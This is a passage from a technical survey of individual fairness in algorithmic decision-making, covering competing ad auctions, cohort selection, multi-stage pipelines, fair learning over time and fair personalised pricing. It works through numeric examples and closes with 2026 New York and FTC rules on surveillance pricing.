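| Chance of seeing the job advertisement if the higher bid wins | 10% | 40% |
| Chance of seeing it if the website first draws an advertiser at random | 25% | 25% |

The new parent sees the job advertisement only when the seller does not bid, which gives a chance of 0.2 × 0.5 = 10%. The job advertiser treated both viewers identically, yet one is four times as likely as the other to see the advertisement. Dwork and Ilvento proved that no rule for choosing between bidders solves this in general. For any such rule, and any two tasks whose metrics include some distances strictly between zero and one, there are individually fair advertisers that produce unfair results when they compete. They noted that Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker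 had studied the same effect in real advertisements for science and technology careers.

An employer who monitors only group rates may make things worse. In a hypothetical example, half of the qualified women are new mothers, and a job advertisement reaches 40% of men, 40% of other women and 10% of new mothers, or 25% of women overall. If the employer bids more for women until the advertisement reaches 70% of those who are not new mothers, the rates for men and women are equal at 40%, but the rate for new mothers is still 10%. The employer might not notice, because the law may forbid it from collecting data on who has children.

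Competition also gives a dishonest employer a new way to steer people, similar to the steering that worried researchers in the 2010 credit card case. If more women than men mention teamwork on their résumés, an employer who wants men for a technical job can aggressively advertise a second job in team management. Many women will then see that advertisement instead of the one for the technical job, which is the better job.

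Dwork and Ilvento's remedy, RandomizeThenClassify, is the random draw in the last row of the table. The website picks one advertiser with the same probabilities for every viewer, and only that advertiser decides whether to show its advertisement. This preserves each advertiser's fairness, and the advertisers do not have to coordinate. But it fills the space less often, 50% of the time in the example, compared with an average of 75% under competition.

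### Auctions that do not exaggerate small differences

A fairer auction can reduce this cost if advertisers already bid similar amounts for similar people. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (Chawla and Jagadeesan, 2020) starts from the usual rule that the highest bid wins. Suppose advertiser A bids $1.10 for Alice and $1.00 for Bob, while advertiser B bids the reverse. Alice always sees A's advertisement and Bob always sees B's, although each advertiser bids nearly the same amount for both people.

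Chawla and Jagadeesan therefore required value stability. If no advertiser's bids for two people differ by more than a factor of λ, each advertisement's chances of appearing to those two people may differ by at most

1 − λ^(−2ℓ),

where a smaller ℓ makes the rule stricter. The auctioneer does not need to know the similarity metric, because fair bids already reflect it. If the bids are unfair, the rule guarantees nothing, so someone else has to audit the advertisers.

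The inverse-proportional rule starts by giving every advertisement a 100% chance, which is impossible when there are several, and then takes probability away until the total is 100%. Each advertiser loses an amount proportional to 1/bid^ℓ, so low bidders lose the most. For bids of $4, $2 and $1 and an ℓ of 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The chances add up to 300%, so the rule must remove 200 points, in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4.
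2. The lowest bidder's share of the loss is 114 points. It has only 100, so its chance falls to zero and it drops out.
3. The other two have 200% between them. The rule removes 100 points in the ratio 1 to 2, which leaves 67% and 33%.

A proportional rule, which Chawla and Jagadeesan had proposed in earlier work with others, simply gives each advertiser a chance proportional to its bid.

| Bid | Highest bid wins | Proportional | Inverse-proportional |
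|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 100% | 57% | 67% |
| $2 | 0% | 29% | 33% |
| $1 | 0% | 14% | 0% |
| Average value to the advertiser shown | $4.00 | $3.00 | $3.33 |

Under the inverse-proportional rule, Alice has a 52% chance of seeing A's advertisement and Bob has a 48% chance. Under either rule, raising a bid never lowers an advertiser's chance of being shown, so the auctioneer can set prices that make honest bidding the best strategy.

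The last row of the table shows how much value advertisers can lose to fairness. With an ℓ of 1, the inverse-proportional rule always achieves at least three-quarters of the highest possible value, however many advertisers there are. With an ℓ of 4, it achieves at least 92%, but the permitted gap in chances when bids differ by 10% rises from 17 percentage points to 53. Chawla and Jagadeesan proved that when there are many advertisers, no rule with the same stability can guarantee noticeably more unless it uses advance knowledge of the bids. The proportional rule has no minimum that holds for any number of advertisers. If one advertiser bids $1 and 100 others bid 10 cents, it achieves only 18% of the highest possible value, against 91% for the inverse-proportional rule.

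Chawla and Jagadeesan also tested the rules on bids for Yahoo's 1,000 most popular search terms in 2002 and 2003, treating each search term as a person. They compared pairs of terms that attracted mostly the same advertisers. When the highest bid won, some advertiser got all the space for one term and none for the other in at least 30% of pairs, in every month and at every level of similarity. The inverse-proportional rule avoided these swings and kept more than 90% of the value over a wide range of settings. Because the test used search terms instead of people, it is better evidence of how much value stability sacrifices than of discrimination.

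Unlike the proportional rule, the inverse-proportional rule lets small gaps add up, because it limits the gap for each advertisement separately. If Alice is two percentage points less likely than Bob to see each of ten job advertisements, she is 20 points less likely to see any job advertisement. Chawla and Jagadeesan offered a variant that also protects chosen sets of advertisements, but it achieves less value as the sets become more complicated. *Individually-Fair Auctions for Multi-Slot Sponsored Search* (2022) adapts both rules to pages with several advertising spaces and gives an efficient way to compute the prices.

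### Choosing a fixed number of people

An employer with ten vacancies cannot decide on each applicant independently, because every acceptance leaves fewer places for the rest. If it considers applicants in the order they apply and stops when it has filled the vacancies, it favours those who heard about the job first, and these may be friends and relatives of its staff.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that an employer can fill a fixed number of places fairly by considering applicants in random order. The employer accepts each applicant with the probability that a fair procedure assigns, until it has filled every place. If the number of applicants left falls to the number of places left, it accepts everyone left. To do this, the employer must know how many applicants there are. If it has to answer each person immediately, does not know how many more will come, and cannot control the order, no procedure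 is guaranteed to be fair.

Quotas can also make individual fairness impossible. Suppose an employer must hire 20 people, at least ten of them from group A. Group A has ten members, and each has five equally qualified counterparts in group B. The employer must hire everyone in A, which leaves at most ten places for the 50 people in B. At least one member of B therefore has at most a 20% chance of being hired, while an equally qualified member of A is certain to be hired.

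Bairaktari, Langton and colleagues (2020), in *Fair and Useful Cohort Selection*, showed how to find the most useful group that is still fair, without knowing the metric. Random shuffling does not aim for the most useful group. They assume that each candidate already has a fair score between zero and one, and allow two candidates' chances of selection to differ by no more than their scores do. If the scores add up to less than the number of places, the best solution adds the same amount to every score, up to a maximum of one. If they add up to more, it subtracts the same amount from every score, down to a minimum of zero. The results are the candidates' chances of selection, and a final lottery fills exactly the available places while keeping to those chances.

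For two places and four candidates, their example gives these chances:

| Score | Chance of selection | Chance if the first score were 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.3 | 32.5% | 27.5% |
| 0.6 | 62.5% | 57.5% |
| 0.9 | 92.5% | 87.5% |

In the second column, the average total score of the two people chosen is about 1.32, compared with 1.5 for always taking the top two and 0.95 for choosing at random. In the last column, the average total falls to about 1.30 even though the weakest candidate has improved. This happens because the constraint shifts some of the probability of being chosen from the stronger candidates to the weakest one.

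If candidates arrive one at a time, the employer can reject some immediately but has to keep others waiting. Bairaktari and colleagues gave a method that keeps at most 2k + 1/ε people waiting for k places, where ε is the extra difference in chances that the employer tolerates. With ten places and a tolerance of one percentage point, the limit is 120 people.

### Pipelines

Many selections have more than one stage. For example, a company may hire a team for a project and later promote its best performer. Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan (2020), in *Individual Fairness in Pipelines*, showed that such a pipeline can treat equally qualified people in completely different ways even if both stages are fair. By contrast, n lenders can widen the permitted gap by a factor of at most n.

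Suppose Alice and Bob are equally qualified, and a company tosses a coin to decide which of two teams to hire. One team consists of Alice and a star performer, and the other of Bob and a novice. The manager then promotes the better member of the hired team, so Bob has a 50% chance of promotion and Alice has none. Separate audits of the two stages would find nothing wrong, since all four people have a 50% chance of being hired and the manager ranks each team correctly.

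A company could do this deliberately by always placing minority candidates beside stronger colleagues. It could also do so with good intentions, by giving every minority employee an experienced mentor on the team.

Auditing the whole pipeline helps, but the auditor has to decide when to start measuring people's chances. Suppose two people at distance 0.1 each have a 10% chance of being hired. Once hired, one has a 90% chance of promotion and the other 10%. Before hiring, their chances of being promoted are 9% and 1%, a gap of 8 points, which is within the 10 the metric allows. Once both are hired, the gap is 80 points. Dwork and colleagues thought the gap after hiring mattered more when promotion comes long after hiring, and the gap before hiring mattered more when the stages follow quickly, as with résumé screening and interviews.

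Averages can also hide a difference in certainty. One new employee may have a 70% chance of promotion, while an equally qualified colleague has a 70% chance of a job offer that guarantees promotion and a 30% chance of one that rules it out. Both have the same overall chance of promotion, but only the colleague knows when accepting the job whether promotion will follow.

Dwork and colleagues propose choosing teams so that similar people have similar chances of ending up in each kind of team. In the example, Alice and Bob would have to be equally likely to work with the star. The people choosing the teams need only a description of the rules that later managers might use, so the company can still change its pay or promotion policy within those limits. However, it loses some freedom in choosing teams.

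### Different treatment that people prefer

People often want different things, but so far every difference in treatment has counted against a procedure. *Preference-Informed Fairness* (Kim, Korolova and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical university that assigns one job interview to each of three equally qualified students, who each prefer a different employer. Individual fairness requires the students to have the same chance of meeting each employer, so the university cannot give all three their first choice.

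Economists have long used another standard, envy-freeness, under which nobody prefers someone else's outcome to their own. It allows the university to give the three students their first choices, but it is too strict in other cases. If a student with much lower grades wants the same interview as one of the three, envy-freeness would prevent the university from giving it to the stronger student alone.

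Preference-informed fairness combines the two standards. For every pair of people i and j, there must be some alternative outcome for i that

- is within d(i, j) of j's outcome, as the Lipschitz condition requires, and
- i likes no more than the outcome that i actually receives.

For example, suppose j is certain to get an interview, i is at a distance of 0.2 from j, and i wants the same interview. Giving i an 80% chance of it would satisfy the Lipschitz condition, so the university must give i that chance or something i likes at least as much.

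| | Three equal students each get their first choice | A much weaker student gets no interview |
|---|---|---|
| Individual fairness | forbidden | allowed |
| Envy-freeness | allowed | forbidden |
| Preference-informed fairness | allowed | allowed |

If each student values only their first choice, individual fairness satisfies one of the three students on average, while preference-informed fairness satisfies all of them. Kim and colleagues proved that this advantage can grow in proportion to the number of people or outcomes. For many kinds of preferences, finding the best solution is only slightly harder than solving the Fairness LP. Kim and colleagues also extended the definition to competing advertisers.

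The protection depends on knowing what people want. A platform that assumes women prefer part-time work could use that assumption to justify hiding full-time jobs from them. People's choices can also reflect an avoidable conflict. Dwork and Ilvento described a school that offers free breakfasts at the same time as a class for a college entrance exam. Hungry students will probably choose breakfast, but a better solution is to let them take the food to class.

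### Fairness while the decision-maker learns

A new lender does not know who will repay, so its early decisions are partly guesses. Gupta and Kamble (2018), in *Individual Fairness in Hindsight*, asked whether it can correct them without treating similar people differently. They considered decisions between zero and one where everyone prefers a higher number, such as the size of a loan. Let x_t be the decision for the applicant at time t. They compared two rules:

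- Fairness across time: |x_t − x_s| ≤ K × d(t, s) for every two applicants, whoever came first.
- Fairness in hindsight: x_t ≥ x_s − K × d(t, s) for every earlier applicant s.

Here, d(t, s) is the distance between the two applicants. Under the second rule, no applicant can point to a similar earlier applicant who got a much better decision, but later applicants may do better. Gupta and Kamble compared this to courts that follow precedent, and to new laws that change future rulings but seldom past ones.

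They measured the cost of learning by the regret, which is

T × U − expected total earnings,

where T is the number of applicants and U is the highest average earnings that a fixed, individually fair rule could achieve if the lender knew the truth from the start. If regret grows in proportion to T, the lender never stops losing money through ignorance. If it grows more slowly, which researchers call sublinear regret, the average loss per applicant shrinks towards zero.

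Suppose a bank expects 10,000 identical applicants and can lend each of them up to one unit. It gains the amount of the loan if the borrower repays and loses it otherwise. The bank knows that either 75% or 25% of borrowers will repay, but not which. It should lend everyone one unit in the first case and nothing in the second. Under fairness across time, it must give everyone the same loan as the first applicant. If it chooses half a unit, its regret is 2,500 in either case, and any other amount makes the regret larger in one of them. Gupta and Kamble proved that fairness across time leads to linear regret whenever two possible states of the world each have a unique best rule and those rules differ. Allowing larger differences as time passes does not loosen the constraint for identical applicants, because the distance between them is zero.

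#### Cautious fair exploration

Fairness in hindsight lets the bank start low and raise its loans later. Gupta and Kamble's algorithm, CAFE, works as follows:

1. Lend every applicant the same small amount, ε.
2. After each loan, calculate how probable the results so far would be under each hypothesis.
3. Stop exploring when one hypothesis has made the results more than T times as probable as every other hypothesis does.
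4. Treat that hypothesis as true. From then on, use the individually fair rule that earns the most under it while lending everyone at least ε.

Everyone receives at least ε, so moving from step 1 to step 4 never leaves a later applicant worse off than an earlier one.

In the example, let ε be one ten-thousandth of a unit. Each repayment triples the odds of the optimistic hypothesis, and each default divides them by three. The bank stops when repayments outnumber defaults by nine, or defaults outnumber repayments by nine, because 3⁹ is 19,683, which exceeds 10,000. This takes 18 loans on average. The regret is about 9 if most borrowers repay and less than 1 if most default, compared with 2,500 under fairness across time.

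The example assumes that tiny loans are as informative as large ones. In reality, almost anyone can repay a tiny loan, so the bank may learn very little from it. Larger loans teach the bank more quickly, but if most applicants turn out to be bad risks, it must keep lending them that larger amount. Suppose the information from each loan shrinks in proportion to ε^M. Exploration then costs about (log T)/ε^M, and the permanent minimum costs about ε × T. Gupta and Kamble balanced the two by setting ε to T^(−1/(M+1)), which limits regret to the order of

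T^(M/(M+1)) × log T.

| M | Exploratory loan for 10,000 applicants | Growth of regret, apart from logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | none |
| 1 | 0.01 | T^(1/2) |
| 2 | about 0.05 | T^(2/3) |

They also proved that, for some problems, no policy that is fair in hindsight can have regret that grows noticeably more slowly. The fairness constraint causes much of this regret. In one of their examples, a bank without the constraint could learn everything from a single large loan, with a total regret of at most 1.

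In the bank example, the first 18 people receive almost nothing while the bank is learning, and identical people who apply later may receive the full amount. Fairness in hindsight does not count this as unfair, although the early applicants might see it differently. The bank also cannot reduce its loans if the economy worsens. Gupta and Kamble left changing conditions to future work.

#### Fairness at the time of decision

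*Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (Salem, Gupta and Kamble, 2021) extends the idea to any rule that compares people, such as a rule that students should pay at most 90% of the adult price. Each decision must satisfy the rule when compared with all earlier ones. The paper also drops the assumption that the decision-maker chooses from a short list of hypotheses. Instead, the decision-maker knows only that its costs for each group follow a smooth, bowl-shaped curve, and it sees a noisy measurement of the cost after each decision.

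Algorithms usually find the bottom of such a curve by testing two nearby points, moving downhill and turning back after going too far. With a single group, fairness at the time of decision allows movement in only one direction, so an algorithm that overshoots cannot return. Salem and colleagues designed a more cautious method that tests points in the permitted direction and stops short of the estimated bottom. For two groups, its regret grows roughly with the square root of T, the best possible rate even without the fairness rule. For more groups, they proved a rate of about T^(2/3) and conjectured that a more complicated algorithm could achieve the square-root rate. Over a million decisions, ignoring constants and logarithms, total regret would be 1,000 at the square-root rate and 10,000 at the T^(2/3) rate.

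The smoothness of the curve matters here. Salem and colleagues cite two other groups of researchers who assumed only that the curve has a single best point and no sudden jumps. Under that assumption, allowing movement in only one direction raises the best possible rate from about T^(2/3) to T^(3/4).

Other rules compare each decision only with those from the most recent periods. Such a rule would let a bank gradually undo an early mistake or respond to a recession, but an applicant could no longer object that someone similar had received a much larger loan a few years earlier.

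## Similar prices for similar customers

A price is a decision about a person when the seller sets it using that person's data. Personalised pricing means charging each customer what the seller believes they are willing to pay. Sellers often do this through discounts, so customers see the same list price but pay different amounts.

Sellers don't know exactly what each customer would pay, so they can't charge each customer that amount. Instead, they sort customers into segments by features such as location or past purchases, and set one price for each segment. Das, Dhamal and colleagues (2022), in *Individual Fairness in Feature-Based Pricing for Monopoly Markets*, asked how a seller without competitors could set these prices fairly. They were concerned partly because a study of cab fares in Chicago had found higher fares in neighbourhoods with more poverty and more non-white residents.

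### A limit on the gap between prices

Das and colleagues call a set of prices α-fair if

|pᵢ − pⱼ| ≤ α × d(i, j) for every pair of segments i and j,

where pᵢ is the price for segment i and d is a similarity metric on customers' features. This is the Lipschitz condition with the price gap as the outcome distance and α as the constant. If two segments are 0.5 apart and α is $10, their prices may differ by at most $5. Prices can change gradually from one segment to the next, so the seller does not need a lottery to satisfy the rule, as a lender making yes/no decisions does.

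The seller knows how large each segment is and how the chance of a purchase falls as the price rises. Multiplying the price by that chance gives the expected revenue per customer. The seller then chooses the prices that maximize average revenue while keeping the price difference between each pair of segments within that pair's limit. If the revenue from each segment is a concave function of the price, meaning its graph never bends upwards, the problem is a convex program, which standard software can solve.

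Suppose two segments of equal size are 0.5 apart and α is $10. The chance of a purchase falls linearly from 100% at a price of $0 to 0% at $40 in segment A and at $60 in segment B.

| Rule | Price for A | Price for B | Share of A who buy | Share of B who buy | Revenue per customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $20 | $30 | 50% | 50% | $12.50 |
| Gap of at most $5 | $22 | $27 | 45% | 55% | $12.38 |
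| One price for all | $24 | $24 | 40% | 60% | $12.00 |

The cost of fairness is the revenue without the rule divided by the revenue with it. Here it is about 1.01 for the $5 limit and 1.04 for a single price, so the seller loses very little. But the rule limits only the gap between prices, not their level. It lowers the price for B and raises it for A, whose customers are willing to pay less.

### Keeping every price near a pivot

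To solve the convex program, a seller needs to know the whole revenue curve for every segment. Das and colleagues also gave a method that needs only each segment's size, its best price and the revenue at that price. It chooses a common price m, called the pivot, and keeps every segment's price close to it:

|pᵢ − m| ≤ α × Dᵢ / 2,

where Dᵢ is the distance from segment i to the nearest other segment. If a segment's best price lies within this range, the seller charges it. Otherwise the seller charges the nearest price that does.

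These prices are always α-fair, because the prices for two segments can differ by at most α × (Dᵢ + Dⱼ)/2, and neither Dᵢ nor Dⱼ can exceed the distance between the segments. But the method can be stricter than the rule requires. If three segments have the same distances as the three loan applicants in the earlier example (0.1 between A and B, 0.3 between B and C, and 0.4 between A and C) and α is $10, the rule lets the prices for A and C differ by $4. The pivot method keeps A's price within $0.50 of the pivot and C's within $1.50, so the two prices can differ by at most $2.

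The choice of pivot affects revenue, so Das and colleagues' algorithm searches for the pivot with the highest guaranteed revenue. The optimal pivot must be at an end of the price range or at a point where some segment's best price enters or leaves its permitted band. For K segments, there are at most 2K + 2 such points, and the algorithm finds the best one in O(K log K) time. In the example with A and B, if the seller considers prices from $10 to $30, the algorithm chooses a pivot of $22.50 and sets prices of $20 and $25. These prices earn $12.29 per customer, slightly less than the $12.38 the seller could earn with full knowledge of the revenue curves.

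#### The bound on the cost

Das and colleagues proved that when revenue is concave, the best α-fair prices satisfy

cost of fairness ≤ 2 / (1 + αD/R),

where D is the smallest distance between any two segments and R is the width of the range of possible prices. If αD is larger than R, the rule has no effect and the cost is 1.

Suppose prices can run from $10 to $30, the closest segments are 0.5 apart, and α is $10. The permitted gap is $5, which is a quarter of the $20 range, so the cost is at most

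2 / (1 + 0.25) = 1.6.

The seller therefore keeps at least 62.5% of the revenue. With the pivot in the middle of the range, at $20, a segment whose best price is close to $30 pays at least $22.50, which is $12.50 above the bottom of the range. A concave revenue curve lies on or above the straight line from zero at the bottom of the range to its peak, so at $22.50 the seller earns at least 12.5/20, or 62.5%, of the segment's best revenue. The same argument works for a segment whose best price is near $10.

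No better bound is possible under these assumptions. Suppose revenue from one segment falls in a straight line from a peak at $10 to zero at $30, while revenue from an equally valuable segment rises in a straight line from zero at $10 to a peak at $30. If the two prices can differ by at most $5, the seller can earn at most 62.5% of the combined peak revenue, for example by charging the first segment $17.50 and the second $22.50.

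The bound depends on the distance between the two closest segments, not on how many segments there are or how many customers each contains. If the seller divides customers so finely that two segments are only 0.01 apart, the bound in this example rises to 1.99. The guarantee for highly personalised prices is therefore hardly better than 2, although the actual cost may be as small as in the first example.

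The constraint is strictest at α = 0, where it allows no price gap and everyone pays the same price. This is why the bound becomes 2, the same bound that Bergemann, Castro and Weintraub had already proved for a single price compared with the best separate prices. Das and colleagues describe this case as "without any fairness constraints", but removing the constraint would mean making α very large, and the bound would then be 1.

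### When the cost can grow without limit

The bound requires concave revenue. Without that assumption, a small price increase can lose many customers. Das and colleagues considered two segments in which every customer is willing to pay either v₁ or a higher amount, v₂. If the best separate prices break the rule, the best fair prices take one of three forms: v₁ for everyone, v₂ for everyone, or v₁ for one segment and v₁ plus the permitted gap for the other.

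They concluded that the cost can become "arbitrarily bad" as v₂ grows, because the last form of pricing captures almost none of the higher amount. But the seller would not keep using those prices. Suppose the segments are equally large and the permitted gap is $5. In segment A, 80% of customers will pay $1,000. All other customers, in both segments, will pay $10.

| Price for A | Price for B | Revenue per customer | Cost compared with separate prices |
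|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $10 | $405 | (separate prices) |
| $15 | $10 | $11 | 36.8 |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | $400 | 1.01 |

Charging everyone $1,000 is perfectly α-fair and loses only the $10 customers. The cost of 36.8 comes from choosing bad prices, not from the fairness rule.

With two segments, the cost can never exceed 2, whatever customers are willing to pay. Charging everyone the same price satisfies the rule for every α, so it is enough to find a single price that keeps at least half the revenue. Let R₁ and R₂ be the revenues that the seller would earn from the first and second segments if it charged each segment its best price. If the seller charges everyone the first segment's best price, it earns at least R₁, and if it charges everyone the second segment's best price, it earns at least R₂. The larger of R₁ and R₂ is at least half of their sum, so the better of these two prices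 keeps at least half the revenue.

Separate prices can earn almost twice as much revenue as a single price. If 1% of customers will pay up to $100 and the rest will pay up to $1, separate prices earn $1.99 per customer, while a single price of either $1 or $100 earns $1.

The cost can grow with more segments. For K segments, the same argument shows only that some single price keeps at least 1/K of the revenue from separate prices. Suppose there are ten segments: 512 customers will pay $1, 256 will pay $2, 128 will pay $4, and so on, up to one customer who will pay $512. Separate prices earn $512 from each segment, or $5,120 in total. The best single price is $1, which earns $1,023. If the permitted gaps are too small to matter, the cost, measured as the ratio of these revenues, is about 5. With 20 such segments it is about 10, and it keeps growing as segments are added. Das and colleagues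 were therefore right that no fixed limit holds for all markets, but the problem arises from many segments with very different valuations.

### Similarity as closeness in utility

Das and colleagues assumed that someone had already supplied a metric. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2023), in *Utility Fairness in Contextual Dynamic Pricing with Demand Learning*, took it from the demand model. They gave each customer a baseline utility, u, which is a weighted sum of the customer's features and measures how much they want the product before considering its price. The chance of a purchase depends on u minus a multiple of the price. A pricing policy satisfies utility fairness if

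|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ δ × |u(x) − u(y)| for every pair of customers x and y.

Two customers with completely different records must pay the same price if their utilities are equal.

Suppose a customer with utility u buys at price p with probability u − p, where prices are in hundreds of dollars. Without a fairness rule, the best price for each customer is half their utility. In this example, utilities are spread evenly from 0.4 to 0.8, and δ is 0.2.

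| Utility | Price without the rule | Chance of purchase | Price with the rule | Chance of purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | $20 | 20% | $26 | 14% |
| 0.6 | $30 | 30% | $30 | 30% |
| 0.8 | $40 | 40% | $34 | 46% |

The rule makes prices rise more slowly with utility, while the average customer pays the same as before. The seller loses about 1.3% of its revenue, compared with 3.6% if it had to charge everyone $30. Chen and colleagues proved that, for many common demand models, the best fair prices lie on a straight line like this one when δ is not too large.

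#### Why the seller learns more slowly

That straight line causes a problem for a seller who does not yet know what customers want. If price always rises in step with utility, sales records cannot separate the effects of the two. In the example, the fair price is 0.18 + 0.2x, where x is a recorded feature that happens to equal utility. The following models predict exactly the same sales at every price on that line:

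- chance of purchase = x − p
- chance of purchase = 0.18 + 1.2x − 2p

The two models give different best prices. For a customer whose x is 0.6, the most profitable price is $30 under the first model and $22.50 under the second. To find out which model is right, the seller has to try prices away from the line and lose some revenue.

Chen and colleagues proved that the fairness rule makes regret, the total loss from learning, grow at least in proportion to T^(2/3) over T customers. In comparable pricing problems without the rule, regret grows with the square root of T or more slowly.

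The algorithm achieves the T^(2/3) rate. It first experiments with prices to estimate the demand model. It then tries different starting points for the line, sets everyone's price from that line, and increasingly favours the starting points that earn the most. The seller may change its prices at any time, so two identical customers can pay different amounts on different days. Fairness in hindsight would prevent the later customer from paying more.

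Utility fairness also permits two effects of personalised pricing that many people dislike. Customers who badly need the product pay more, because utility is closely related to willingness to pay. Membership of a protected group can also affect the price, through the estimated utility, if it helps to predict demand. The rule only limits how sharply prices can change with utility.

### Friends who compare prices

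Customers may care more about what their friends paid than about an abstract metric. Some earlier research therefore required a seller to charge connected members of a social network similar prices. *Personalized Pricing in Social Networks with Individual and Group Fairness Considerations* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2025) reports that this led to nearly uniform prices in most networks. A few links usually connect any two people, so their prices could not be far apart. Researchers then let the seller leave some people out, which made finding the most profitable prices computationally hard.

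Chen, Qian and colleagues did not limit the gaps. Instead, they assumed that a customer who pays more than the average of their friends' prices buys less, and one who pays less than that average buys more. The formula for expected demand is

demand × (1 − η),

where η runs from −1 for a great bargain to 1 for a great injustice. It changes faster when customers pay too much, because people tend to react more strongly to a loss than to a gain. The retailer maximises its profit while keeping the average prices for two protected groups within a fixed gap.

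Their method, FairPricing, trains a neural network to set prices from customers' features and friendships. They tested it on two samples of Pokec, a Slovak social network, with gender as the protected attribute and a maximum gap of 0.5 between the average prices for men and women. The friendships and profiles were real, but the demand was simulated. These results are for one of the two samples, with linear demand.

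| Method | Average profit | Gap between men and women | Average price minus friends' price |
|---|---|---|---|
| One price for all | 5.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Features only | 10.21 | 0.27 | 9.06 |
| Features and friendships (GCN) | 10.85 | 0.16 | −45.64 |
| Features and friendships (GraphSAGE) | 11.94 | 0.43 | −8.52 |

With GCN and GraphSAGE, two standard kinds of network model, customers pay less than their friends on average. This is possible only if people who count heavily in others' comparisons pay more. For example, a popular customer might have four friends who know nobody else in the network. If she pays $50 and they pay $10 each, all four feel that they have a bargain. Each of them pays $40 less than their only friend, while she pays $40 more than her friends, so the average difference across the five is −$24 even though she pays five times as much as each of the others.

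In the simulation, with the sensitivity settings for the sample in the table, the bargain would nearly double the expected demand of each of the four friends and reduce the popular customer's demand almost to zero. The retailer could therefore profit by using her as a decoy. The formula can also give a customer with a 75% chance of buying one item an expected demand of about 1.5 items, which is impossible. These assumptions may account for part of the extra profit.

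Unlike the Lipschitz condition, network fairness compares only people who know each other, whether or not they are similar, so it allows identical strangers to be charged different prices. A retailer could avoid complaints by giving each circle of friends its own price.

### Protected groups and access

Chen, Qian and colleagues distinguish individual unfairness in pricing, which they treat mainly as something customers perceive and react to, from fairness between groups, which governments typically enforce. They cite evidence that women pay more for personal care products and that some racial groups pay more for test preparation, as well as a New York State bill against gender-based prices. If society mainly wants to protect groups, a rule about similar individuals may not achieve that.

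The α-fair rule gives groups some protection. By the same argument as the earthmover theorem, two groups' average prices can differ by at most α times the earthmover distance between them. With α at $10, average prices can differ by up to $2 for groups that are 0.2 apart and up to $8 for groups that are 0.8 apart. A regulator who considers $8 too much has to change the metric, lower α or add a group limit.

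A group limit alone has the same weakness as equal approval rates, since two nearly identical women could still pay very different prices. A retailer loses sales to individual unfairness only if customers find out, so it has less reason to avoid unfair prices it can hide.

Equal prices are not always good for poorer customers. In *Fairness, Welfare, and Equity in Personalized Pricing* (2021), Nathan Kallus and Angela Zhou argued that personalised prices can widen access to beneficial goods while raising revenue or making better use of a subsidy budget. Their examples were vaccine subsidies and interest rates on very small loans.

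A limit on price gaps can reduce access. Suppose 100 customers will each pay $30 for a vaccine and another 100 can pay only $10.

| Permitted gap | Price for richer customers | Price for poorer customers | Revenue | People vaccinated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | $30 | $10 | $4,000 | 200 |
| $12 | $22 | $10 | $3,200 | 200 |
| $5 | $30 | $30 | $3,000 | 100 |

With a $12 limit, everyone gets the vaccine and the richer customers save $8 each. With a $5 limit, serving both groups would earn at most $2,500, so the seller charges everyone $30 and none of the poorer customers can afford the vaccine. A stricter fairness rule can therefore hurt the people it was supposed to help. A regulator could avoid this by limiting markups above the standard price but not discounts for poorer customers.

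In 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) reviewed the limited economic research on personalised pricing for a proposed policy. It concluded that the practice probably raises profits, that some customers gain while others lose, and that customers are less likely to benefit as the methods become more sophisticated.

### The law in late 2026

American lawmakers have recently focused on the data used to set prices. On 12 November 2026, the New York City Council passed a bill against surveillance pricing, the usual political term for basing prices on personal data. Kim (2026) reported in *NYC Council passes ban on 'surveillance pricing' that relies on personal data* that the bill covers data such as demographics, credit, browsing history and past purchases, both online and in stores.

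The vote was 44 to 5 (Smalley, 2026, *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*). The city could fine a company up to $1,000 for each violation. Genuine and transparent discounts would remain legal, including loyalty programmes and lower prices for students and veterans. Mayor Zohran Mamdani welcomed the vote, but the bill was not yet law the next day. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, urged him to sign it (*New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*).

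Seattle's mayor had signed a similar ban in October. The New York State legislature passed its own in June, with some exceptions. The bill did not ban digital price tags, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*. As of 13 November, Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet signed it. New York State's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025 already requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Smalley also quotes a lawyer at the Center for Democracy and Technology who lists New Jersey, Connecticut and Maryland as states with similar bans.

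At the federal level, the FTC has no power to ban personalised pricing outright, but it can act against unfair or deceptive practices. It published a draft in August, the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), which explains how it intends to use that power. When customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a business that personalises it should clearly disclose:

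- that the price is personalised
- the basis for the personalisation, such as an estimate of what the customer will pay
- the types of data used

Telling customers only that a price is "specially selected" for them would probably mislead them. The draft gives seven examples of undisclosed pricing that would raise concerns. They include a grocery chain that charges more to deliver milk to a home with several children, and a rideshare company that charges more for a trip to a medical facility because its data suggest a life-threatening emergency. The FTC accepts that the prices of credit and insurance must vary with individual risk.

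The commissioners approved the draft 2–0 and took comments until 25 September, according to DLA Piper's *FTC seeks comment on proposed enforcement policy statement regarding personalized pricing* (2026). The statement would not be binding, and the FTC would still have to prove a violation of existing law in any case it brought. In October, the FTC also ordered nine companies, including Uber, DoorDash, Walmart and Target, to explain how they use personal data to set prices and pay. The FTC acknowledges that nobody knows exactly how common personalised pricing is.

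#### Restricting data is not a Lipschitz rule

The New York City bill restricts what a seller may use to set a price, and the FTC's draft concerns what customers know about how the price is set. The α-fair rule depends only on how far apart the prices are, so prices that meet one of these standards can fail another.

| Practice | α-fair rule | New York City bill | FTC draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices of $22 and $27 based on browsing history, for segments 0.5 apart with α at $10, without disclosure | allowed | banned | probably unlawful |
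| The same prices with full disclosure | allowed | banned | probably not deceptive |
| An advertised half-price offer for students | banned if the metric ignores student status | allowed | disclosure is enough |
| The same price for everyone | allowed | allowed | allowed |

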